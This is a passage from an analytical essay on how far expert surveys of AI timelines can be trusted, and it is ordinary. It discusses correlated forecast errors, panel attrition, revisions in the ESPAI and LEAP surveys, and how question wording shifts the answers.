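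One survey can't show either fault, because it contains no revisions. A second survey gives only one revision per person on each question, so a useful test needs many questions or many rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's impact on society by 2040 in LEAP's eighth wave, which is a start, but not enough for such a test.

A similar rule applies to quantities such as dates. The squared revisions to a person's average forecast should add up, in expectation, to the variance of their original forecast. An expert whose forecast for a milestone has a standard deviation of 15 years should expect a total of 225, the same as nine revisions of five years each. A five-year revision is unremarkable for that expert but hard to justify for someone who claimed to know the date to within a year or two. Surveys that ask only for a single best date don't measure this uncertainty,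 and Augenblick and Rabin prove that without such a measure, no sequence of revisions can be called unreasonable.

A group's average forecast can also move too little even when each member behaves sensibly. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, explain how this happens among economic forecasters. Suppose the true outlook improves by 10 points, and each forecaster has a private estimate of the change. Each knows the estimate is unreliable and gives it only half weight. The errors mostly cancel out across the group, so the average estimate is close to 10 points, but the average forecast rises by only about 5. A steady consensus may therefore not reflect all the evidence the forecasters have between them.

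### Why a large sample may not help

Averaging forecasts works when individual errors cancel out. If one expert expects a milestone in 2035 and another in 2045, and it arrives in 2040, each is off by five years but their average is right. If it arrives in 2055, the experts miss by 20 and 10 years, and their average misses by 15, no better than the typical expert. The review *Forecasting* (2020) gives the general rule that averaging two forecasts beats picking one at random only if the truth lies between them.

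Experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences will often be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of s², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of the average error among n experts is then:

s² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

Only the second term shrinks as the number of experts grows. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s². The last column shows how many independent experts would give the same variance as an unlimited number of correlated ones.

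| Correlation r | 10 experts | 300 experts | Worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.003 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 10 experts to 300 reduces the typical error by less than 5%. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Adding a few experts who rely on different evidence would usually be more useful than recruiting hundreds more of the same kind.

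Estimating r requires many past forecasts with known outcomes, so it is easier in fields with frequent results. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined models that forecast infectious diseases. Averaging 28 unbiased models with independent errors should have improved accuracy by 97%. The actual improvement was 34%, mostly because the models tended to be wrong at the same time, although many were probably also biased.

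AI tools could become a new source of shared error. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of different AI models have a correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Experts who consult AI models before answering a survey could therefore all pick up the same mistake. According to the paper, this has not happened yet because human forecasters still bring their own expertise.

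Experts can also influence each other directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research by Lorenz and colleagues, who found that social influence makes people's estimates converge without making them more accurate. Growing agreement among AI experts could therefore mean they have learned something or they have influenced each other.

A survey can't distinguish these cases, because the differences between answers reflect only the errors that experts don't share. Suppose 300 experts give dates with a standard deviation of 10 years. Treating them as a random sample of independent judgements gives a margin of error of about 1.1 years on the average. But if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the shared error also has a standard deviation of 10 years, and the margin for the same answers should be nearly 20 years.

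Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls of voters also have shared errors, but those are errors in measuring what voters think. A survey could record every expert's opinion perfectly and still be badly wrong about the future.

### Disagreement and uncertainty

In an election poll, a 54 to 46 split between two candidates estimates the result. The same split among experts doesn't mean that an event has a 54% probability, because experts can agree with each other and still be very unsure. For example, 100 experts might all give an event a 60% chance.

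Surveys that ask each expert for a range can separate disagreement between experts from the uncertainty of each one. For most quantities, LEAP's panellists give three figures. They think there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be below the first, a 50% chance that it will be below the second and a 75% chance that it will be below the third. Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth probability curve to each person's three figures. They use a beta curve for quantities with both a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma curve for those with a limit on only one side. They then combine the curves into one pooled distribution, using the survey weights, and divide its variance into two parts:

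total variance = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

In an invented example, one expert expects AI to assist with 20% of work hours and another expects 40%. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the average individual variance is 100. The two means are each 10 points from their midpoint, so the variance between them is also 100. Half of the total variance comes from the experts' individual uncertainty and half from their disagreement.

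LEAP's actual split is very similar. Across all the questions in its first three waves that allowed a range, 51% of the variation came from disagreement between experts and 49% from uncertainty within each expert's forecast. The split varies by question, and disagreement accounts for 47% for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. A quarter of the experts put their middle estimate for that share at 9% or below, and a quarter at 30% or above. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was almost as wide, at 9% to 28%.

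The spread of the experts' middle estimates understates the total uncertainty. On the work-hours question, the pooled distribution has a standard deviation of 22 points, while disagreement between the experts alone would give about 15. For 2025, disagreement explained only 35% of the variation on this question, so the experts differed more, relative to their own uncertainty, about the more distant future.

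The split depends partly on the fitted curves, because three figures don't directly describe the lowest and highest quarters of a person's distribution, and extreme values have a large effect on a variance. More importantly, neither part measures shared error. If every expert overlooks the same obstacle to using AI at work, all their curves will be too high, but the 51% and 49% could stay the same.

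Many surveys ask each person for only one figure, so researchers sometimes use disagreement between respondents as a substitute for each respondent's uncertainty. Clements and colleagues review tests of this using surveys of economic forecasters in the United States, Britain and the euro area, and conclude that most of the evidence is against it. They also report that American forecasters' ranges were too wide for horizons of up to a year but too narrow for the following year. If AI experts are similarly overconfident about distant outcomes, even LEAP's pooled distributions will be too narrow.

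### Forecasters who influence the outcome

Some experts help decide the outcomes they are asked to forecast. A transport official who helps license driverless trucks is partly stating an intention when asked whether such trucks will be legal by 2030, but is only making a judgement when asked how many haulage firms will buy them.

About a quarter of LEAP's industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel's fourth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, included questions about technology companies' hiring, valuations and construction of very large data centers. An engineer at one of these companies probably has little say in its hiring plans but may know what they are. Several panellists skip questions because they have inside information, so some answers may leave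 out the people who know most.

The influence of a senior executive can be much larger. Suppose a company accounts for 30% of all spending on AI data centers, and its finance chief intends to raise its budget by half. If the company carries out this plan, total spending will rise by 15% even if no other company changes its spending. That part of the finance chief's forecast has the weaknesses of any intention, since the company may run short of money or change its plans. The rest is a judgement about what other companies will do. Asking executives only about total spending mixes the two, so it would be better to ask them separately about their own company and about the others.

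Executives also have reasons to sound confident in public, because they need investors and recruits. Murphy and colleagues contrast their panel with the leaders of AI companies, who had publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates ranging from 2026 to 2029. On average, the panel's experts gave a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario, which was the closest of the three scenarios to those predictions. The leaders may have seen results that outsiders hadn't, so the gap doesn't prove that they were exaggerating.

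Working in the industry doesn't seem to explain the gap by itself. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between industry staff and the panel's other experts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI company employees, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and found that differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within each. Neither study shows what the few people who control the largest budgets would say in a confidential survey.

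Experts' own answers decide the outcome of some questions, as voters' choices decide an election. In LEAP's question about the three scenarios, experts forecast what percentage of panellists will choose each one at the end of 2030. A forecast could be right even if all the panellists misjudge the state of AI then. In a similar question, experts forecast what percentage will say that factors such as cost or regulation have slowed AI adoption. Stable opinions on the panel make these results more predictable, but the results depend on the panel's opinions as well as on AI.

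### When a published forecast changes the outcome

Forecasters who have no power over an outcome may still affect it by publishing their forecasts. Clements and colleagues note that expectations help determine many economic and financial outcomes, because people act on them. A survey can have this effect only if the people who control the outcome hear about it, believe it, and have time to act differently.

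Suppose 20% of haulage firms would buy driverless trucks by 2035, and the firms expect this. A widely reported survey then predicts 30%. Some firms become afraid of falling behind, and purchases rise by 0.4 percentage points for each point the forecast is above 20%. Purchases therefore reach 24%, and the forecast misses by 6 points instead of the 10 it would have missed by if it had influenced no one. It would be exactly right only if purchases rose by a full point for each point above 20%.

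Warnings can lead people to prevent the outcome that was forecast. If experts correctly foresee that 30% of truck drivers will lose their jobs unless the government steps in, and the government then restricts driverless trucks, perhaps only 10% will. The forecast will later appear to be wrong by 20 percentage points, even though the experts were right about what would have happened without the restrictions.

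Conditional questions can reduce this problem. Karger and colleagues asked experts for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for estimates of how much each of six policies would change economic growth and the share of adults in the labor force. With rapid progress, the experts expected that share to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. If a government adopts one of the six policies and the share falls by less, researchers will have the experts' estimate of how much difference the policy should have made, but they will have no such estimate for policies the survey left out.

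Forecasts of feasibility are probably less likely to affect what happens than forecasts of deployment, because the leading laboratories know more about their own progress than they could learn from any survey. But a haulage firm deciding whether to buy driverless trucks has to guess what others will do, and a published survey may be one of the few sources it has.

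## How far AI experts' forecasts move when they are asked again

A firm that plans around a survey of AI experts needs to know whether those experts would give the same answers a year or two later. Most repeat surveys have questioned new samples, so they show only how the group's forecast moved. Two projects went back to the same people, with the 2019 survey recontacting ESPAI's 2016 respondents and LEAP repeating a question after nine months.

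The table shows when each group expected a 50% chance of HLMI, and how far away that was when they answered.

| Surveys | Respondents | Group date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2019 | Separate samples | 2058, then 2060 | 42, then 41 |
| 2016 and 2019 | The same 49 people | 2062, then 2076 | 46, then 57 |
| 2016 and 2022 | Separate samples | 2061, then 2060 | 45, then 37 |
| 2022 and 2023 | Separate samples | 2060, then 2047 | 37, then 24 |

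The 2016 sample appears with two dates, 2058 and 2061, because the researchers combined the same answers in different ways. Zhang and colleagues took the median of the numbers that describe each person's fitted curve, while Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. The 2022 date was 2059 before Grace and colleagues made small changes to their code and data cleaning. A difference of two or three years between these dates therefore means very little.

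### The same researchers three years later

Separate samples of experts in 2016 and 2019 forecast almost the same date, but for different milestones. The 2019 definition was looser than ESPAI's in 2016, so machines should meet it sooner. If opinions had stayed the same, the 2019 forecast should have been earlier, so expert opinion may have shifted towards later dates.

When the recontacted researchers answered the original question again, their group date was 14 years later than before. Their 2016 date had been close to the full sample's, so they weren't unusual to begin with. Perhaps they became more doubtful while newcomers to the field expected faster progress, which would leave the overall date about where it was.

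Forty-nine people are too few to establish that the average forecast changed between 2016 and 2019. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference using randomization tests, which shuffle the 2016 and 2019 labels on the answers many times and count how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. As a rough guide, an average change of 14 years among 49 people is within the margin of error if their individual revisions have a standard deviation of 50 years or more. That much variation is possible when some researchers think in decades and others in centuries.

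The result also depends on the form of the question. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed years, a separate test found a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 3% of the time. Among those who gave dates for fixed probabilities, such as 50%, the p-value was 0.86, so there was no sign of a change. With two tests, the chance that at least one falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck is almost 10%. A simple correction lowers the threshold to 0.025, and the first p-value is slightly above that.

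### Nearer milestones

The 2019 survey also asked about 18 narrower milestones from 2016. In separate samples, the forecast dates for 13 of them were earlier in 2019 than in 2016. The date for an AI-written novel on the New York Times bestseller list moved 24.7 years earlier, from 2059 to 2034. The date for AI matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29.3 years earlier, and the date for AI proving theorems fit for leading journals moved 11.9 years earlier.

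Earlier dates in the 2019 survey don't necessarily reflect a real change in beliefs. Zhang and colleagues argue that they must, because the 2016 survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would have achieved it and made it public, which can't happen before it is feasible. But each milestone had only about 36 forecasts on average, and just three of the 18 changes were statistically significant, on one of two tests. The change for the bestseller milestone wasn't one of them. The survey also changed the years it offered to people who gave probabilities, from 10, 20 and 50 years ahead to 1, 5 and 10, which may itself have led to earlier dates.

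Forecasts from people who answered both times did not move earlier in the same way. Forty-one of them forecast milestones in both years, with fewer than ten pairs of answers for any one milestone, and taken together their forecasts did not differ significantly between the years. Among those who gave dates for fixed probabilities, the 2019 dates were later (p = 0.041), perhaps because the wording changed from "feasible" to "achieved".

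The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared ESPAI's median answers for 32 milestones in 2016 and 2022. Twenty-seven dates had moved later and five earlier, and the median change was three years later. The theorems, the Putnam competition and the bestseller moved earlier by the most years, and these same three had also moved so much by 2019. Since two new samples agree on these three, they are the best evidence that researchers' expectations really changed. The size of the change is less certain, because Alexander's table gives the 2016 date for the bestseller as 2046, 13 years earlier than the date Zhang and colleagues calculated.

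Alexander suggests that many experts place anything that sounds moderately hard five or ten years away, whichever year they are asked. Forecasts made this way would have moved by six years between the surveys, while forecasts of a fixed date would not have moved at all. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two.

But even a careful forecaster may push a date back. If an expert believes that a milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the date by which it has a 50% chance of arriving stays about 6.6 years away until the milestone arrives. Anyone who said 2020 in 2016 had to choose a later date in 2022 if the milestone hadn't been reached. Neither reason explains the poker forecast, which moved from 2019 to 2027 even though, by Alexander's reckoning, AI had already met that milestone in 2019.

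### The shift between 2022 and 2023

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months to October 2023. Grace and colleagues tested the change among respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities and found a p-value of 0.0001. The forecast for when all occupations would be automated moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

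Experts shortened the waits for HLMI and full automation by about 35% each, though the wait for full automation fell by much more in years. The wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24, and the wait for full automation from about 142 years to 93. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027, which reduced the wait from seven years to four. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, 21 dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved one year earlier.

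The 2023 survey recruited from four extra publication venues, but this probably made little difference, because the 58% of respondents who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the whole sample. A different mix of question forms can't explain the shorter forecasts either, because both forms gave a shorter wait for HLMI in 2023 than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. People who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 34 years away, and those who gave dates put it 17 years away.

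A change in who replied is harder to rule out. The response rates were similar, but 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so people with a strong prior interest did not dominate the sample.

Data from people who answered several rounds would help, but few people did. Alexander reports that about 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, which is even fewer than in the 2019 panel. The published comparison between 2022 and 2023 uses whole samples, so it doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds. But newcomers alone could hardly have caused the shift. If a third of the 2023 respondents had entered the field since 2022, and everyone else still expected HLMI in 2060, the newcomers would have had to say 2021, two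 years before the survey, to bring the average down to 2047.

The year's news most likely caused the experts' forecasts to shift together. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, followed by GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude, and many prominent people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power have also shifted towards earlier dates over about five years. They think that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. The agreement does make it less likely that the shift came from a quirk of ESPAI's sample, but people who trade in prediction markets and build models follow the same news and read each other's forecasts, so all of these forecasts could have moved too far or not far enough.

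### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP offers a cleaner comparison because it can match each panellist's answers across surveys. It asked panellists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

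Each panellist divides 100% probability between the levels. Their expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by these probabilities. Someone who gives 30% to level 7, 50% to level 8 and 20% to level 9 has an expected level of 7.9. Moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level raises the expected level by 0.20. The calculation treats all steps as equal, so going from credit cards to electricity counts as much as going from agriculture to the rise of humans.

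The Forecasting Research Institute matched 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, and also reports the change among the public.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among participants, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Most of these changes canceled out in the average, but the remaining rise is probably too large to be chance. If revisions follow a bell curve with 74% of them within one level, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels. LEAP had 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 participants were experts. The margin of error is about 0.12 levels for the experts' average change and roughly a quarter of a level for the superforecasters'.

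Individual answers moved more than a steady flow of news would justify. More than a quarter of participants moved by over one level, so the average squared revision was at least 0.26. For someone whose original forecast had a standard deviation of one level, squared revisions should add up to about 1 over the period to 2040. At least a quarter of that movement happened in the first nine months, about a twentieth of the period. Perhaps those months were unusually eventful. But some people had probably forgotten how they divided their probabilities in 2025 and worked out a new answer. It would take a third round to tell how many.

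The rise in the averages does fit what happened in AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little and superforecasters even less. In LEAP, the superforecasters revised their forecasts most, and the gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Both groups may have responded to the same evidence, or the experts' earlier answers, which LEAP had published by then, may have influenced the superforecasters.

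The next two waves don't seem to add another comparison. Neither Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the May and June wave, nor its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on the June and July wave, reports a repeated question. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, but this isn't a three-year move from ESPAI's 2047 because LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, the forecast is for when most panellists will agree that such a system exists, and it assumes that this happens before 2100.

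### Are experts steadier than voters?

LEAP's 74% isn't directly comparable to the 88% of American voters in Griffin's later panel who voted as they had said they would, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts are less steady. A voter either keeps to a candidate or doesn't, but the Forecasting Research Institute chose how far an expert could move and still count as having stayed put. Its limit of one level is generous, because the group averages all lie between 7 and 8.1. An expert who went from 7.1 to 8.0 would fall within the limit, despite moving most of the way from credit cards to electricity.

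The level a panellist considers most probable is a closer equivalent to a voter's choice. Among the matched experts, the share who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, so at least 15% of them changed their answer. That is well above the 4% and 7% of voters who switched in Griffin's panels, and similar to the one in six who switched in the last 60 days of campaigns in ten countries. However, an expert who gives 34% to level 7 and 33% to level 8 would switch after a tiny change of opinion, and few voters are so evenly split between candidates.

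The time horizons also differ. Griffin followed voters until they voted, but after LEAP's second round experts still had more than 13 years to revise their forecasts before 2040. ESPAI's forecast date hardly moved for six years before it jumped, so one stable period is weak evidence that the next will be stable. A steady forecast also counts for less than a steady voting intention, because it doesn't help bring about the outcome.

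### Who drops out

A panel's average forecast can change when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five experts expect a milestone in 2040 and five expect it in 2080. If two of the second group stop answering, the average falls from 2060 to 2055. Comparing only people who answered both times avoids this problem, but those who left might have revised their forecasts differently from those who stayed.

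Only about a quarter of the people surveyed in 2016 replied in 2019. Zhang and colleagues found that 29% of those who didn't reply had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. This could matter because researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner in all three ESPAI surveys. But when they considered all the recorded characteristics together, none was significantly linked to replying. The 2016 forecasts of the 49 people in the comparison were only four years later than those of the full sample, so drop-out doesn't seem to have depended much on the original forecast, though it could still have depended on what people came to believe afterwards.

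Surveys of economists have a much longer record of drop-out. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, studied the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. From 1991 to 2014, about 39 people answered each survey, of whom an average of 1.4 were new and 1.4 were about to leave. Both newcomers and leavers were less accurate than regular members at assigning probabilities to different ranges of inflation. For economic growth, all groups' probabilities were about equally accurate, but leavers' single best estimates were worse.

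Once Clements allowed for lasting differences between individuals, forecasters who left the survey were no longer clearly worse at predicting inflation. This suggests that weaker forecasters are more likely to leave, not that people get careless before leaving. Newcomers still did worse, so practice may help. LEAP's panellists were all new to the survey in its first wave, and by the eighth they had months of practice at giving probabilities. Some of the changes in their answers may come from this practice rather than from news about AI.

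LEAP loses far fewer people between waves than the 2019 survey did over three years. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 of the experts and 58 of the superforecasters answered in late summer 2025, or 84% in total. The 264 people who answered both the first and eighth waves are about two-thirds of the original panel, though some of the others may have skipped a wave and come back. If two-thirds of the experts answered both waves and the rest didn't change their forecasts, the average rise across all the experts would have been 0.13 levels instead of 0.20. To cancel out the rise completely, the missing third would have had to lower their forecasts by an average of 0.4 levels.

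## How question wording changes AI experts' answers

Researchers can learn something about how firm experts' forecasts are without waiting for a second survey. They randomly split one sample in half and ask each half the same question in different words. Both halves answer in the same few weeks, so later news and people dropping out can't explain a difference between them. Because the split is random, the halves should hold similar views. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

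When each half of the sample has 500 people, chance alone can produce a gap of about 6 percentage points between two shares near 50%, so small surveys can detect only large wording effects. The method also misses people who answer at random, because random errors mostly average out within each half. Two wordings can therefore give the same average even if many experts hold their opinions as weakly as the voters who changed their answers between interviews.

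### Asking for dates or for probabilities

ESPAI has included this kind of test since 2016. It gives some respondents fixed probabilities and asks for dates, and gives others fixed numbers of years and asks for probabilities. A consistent expert would give the same forecast either way.

The two forms give very different forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from the 2023 survey. Among people who gave dates, the median was 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 20 years for a 50% chance. Among people who gave probabilities, the median was 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years. The second group's answers imply waits twice as long, the same ratio as between the 17 and 34 years that Grace and colleagues got from fitted curves.

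The same thing happens with narrower milestones. Respondents who gave probabilities put the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 at a median of 50%. Only about 15% of those who gave dates thought the chance would reach 50% later than 2043.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues had found an effect of the question form in all their forecasting questions and in pilot studies. For the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues reported that people who gave dates had 57% shorter timelines, but their own regression implies a smaller effect. The regression predicts the natural logarithm of the number of years, and its coefficient for the date form is −0.570. To convert this into a ratio:

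e^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

The waits were therefore 43% shorter, though the margin of error is wide, from about 17% to 61%. The same calculation for 2016, when the coefficient was −0.34, gives waits that were 29% shorter.

Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites their result to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of characteristics they tested at once. The 2019 survey would be weak evidence by itself, but experts also predicted earlier dates when asked the date form of the question in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

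This doesn't show which form is more accurate. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence, so there is little to check their forecasts against. In 2016, Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on forecasting, so they averaged the answers to the two forms, which is reasonable when there is no reason to prefer one.

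### A newer test with a different result

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, tried both forms in May 2024 with 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. They asked when an AI system would exist that has subjective experience, meaning it perceives or feels things from its own point of view. This time both forms gave a date of about 2050 for a 50% chance, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.88).

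The rest of the forecast did depend on the form. The table gives the median probability from the AI researchers' fitted curves.

| By the year | People who gave probabilities | People who gave dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2034 | 30% | 12% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% |

The curves happen to cross near 2050, so comparing only the 50% dates would suggest that the wording made no difference. The match at 2050 also depends on curve fitting, because respondents gave probabilities only for 2024, 2034 and 2100.

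One reason for the gap in 2100 may be that people who gave dates could not answer "never". Someone who doubts that AI will ever have experiences can give a low probability when asked about 2100, but must name a year when asked when the chance will reach 90%. Asked separately, the researchers put the chance that AI will never have subjective experience at 29% on average, with a median of 10%.

Earlier in the same questionnaire, the researchers had chosen the first year in which AI would be more likely than not to have subjective experience. Given the options 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never", 59% chose 2024 or 2034. Yet those who later gave a probability for 2034 had a median of only 25%. This isn't a clean comparison, because the first question used a shorter definition and people with 2050 in mind may have rounded to 2034, but the gap is still large for people answering one questionnaire.

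The description of the milestone also affected the answers. The surveyed researchers' median estimate was a 70% chance that AI with subjective experience will exist by 2100, but only a 40% chance for AI that can experience pain and suffering. Some of this difference makes sense, because a system might perceive things without being able to suffer. But the definition of subjective experience had already mentioned pain, and Dreksler and colleagues suspect that emphasizing pain and emotion makes people more skeptical.

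### All tasks or all occupations

ESPAI also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) and others when machines will be able to do every occupation. The table shows when each group thought the chance would reach 50%, as reported by Grace and colleagues.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
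| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The experts' forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than their date for tasks, but it was at least 69 years later each time.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. Respondents may think an occupation involves more than its separate tasks, or they may have been thinking about when machines would be adopted. Also, only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of a hard case first could easily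 have led them to give a later date.

A third approach asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Projecting the same pace forward gave a median of 19 years to reach human level, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations.

The choice of milestone and the form of the question can both shift a forecast in the same direction. In a single 2023 survey of AI experts, the median respondent who gave dates expected a 50% chance that all tasks could be automated within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities expected only a 10% chance that all occupations could be automated within 50 years.

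Readers are more likely to see the earlier date, for tasks, than the later one, for occupations. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both.

### Percentages or odds

A question about human extinction showed a much larger wording effect. For a study published in 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample gave odds in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. Their median was 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the second estimate was 750,000 times lower.

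The odds format and the examples changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which made the difference. In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's announcement of the study, one reader thought the examples mattered more, while another expected the effect to persist with few examples because people mostly meet odds in connection with very unlikely events, such as winning a lottery. Percentages can mislead too, since somebody who considers extinction extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero.

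These respondents were members of the public, so the result doesn't show how AI experts would react. It is also weak evidence about forecasts near 50%, where "1 in 2" is as familiar as the percentage. But it is a good reason to distrust small percentages for extreme risks unless researchers have also asked for the estimates in another format.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP asked experts to forecast what percentage of panellists would choose each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the best match at the end of 2030. On average, they forecast 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute's report at first presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

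In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow (2025) objected that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose it anyway. The expected share is:

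0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

The expected share is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as it does here. An expert who gives the most likely share instead will answer 10%, and one who misreads the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress will answer 20%. The expected share is guaranteed to equal that chance only if the expert thinks the panel will be unanimous and right.

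Some panellists probably misread the question. One forecaster who took part said in the discussion that he had mistaken it for a question about the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. Nobody knows how many others misread it.

One of the report's authors replied that asking for votes allows the institute to reward accurate forecasts. This is an advantage because votes can be counted even if people never agree on which scenario came true. It justifies asking the question, but not reporting the answers as probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. This figure therefore can't be compared directly with AI company leaders' predictions of when human-level AI will arrive.

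Yarrow also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Seeing this labeled "slow" might have led respondents to expect more progress. The report's author replied that "best match" also covers anything slower, that other LEAP questions allow for a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

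Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the answers were reassuring because respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it too ambitious. Yarrow answered that the wording could equally have produced a low figure. Yarrow is right that one version of a question can't settle this. The institute could have shown a random half of the panel a slower "slow" scenario and compared the answers. The author says that LEAP does include tests of wording and that results will follow.

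### From the answers to a headline date

Even when the wording stays the same, the forecast date that researchers publish depends on how they fit a curve to each person's three answers and how they combine the curves.

The choice of curve fitted to each person's answers has little effect on the group forecast. ESPAI uses gamma curves, which have two adjustable parameters and can't always pass through three points, so some fit poorly. For one person who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Gamma curves also imply that the milestone will eventually arrive, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so they can't represent the view that it may never happen.

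The method of combining the curves matters more. Averaging the years is misleading because a few people give enormous numbers. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, and the mean was 1,310. For a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

Grace and colleagues average the probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski takes the median. Suppose five experts put the chance of a milestone by 2060 at 2%, 5%, 10%, 80% and 98%. The mean is 39% and the median is 10%. For 2100, they answer 40%, 70%, 95%, 100% and 100%, which gives a mean of 81% and a median of 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher, so its curve is steeper and suggests more certainty about the timing, even though both methods use the same answers.

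Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. The table compares the resulting dates with the dates he got when he recalculated using the original method.

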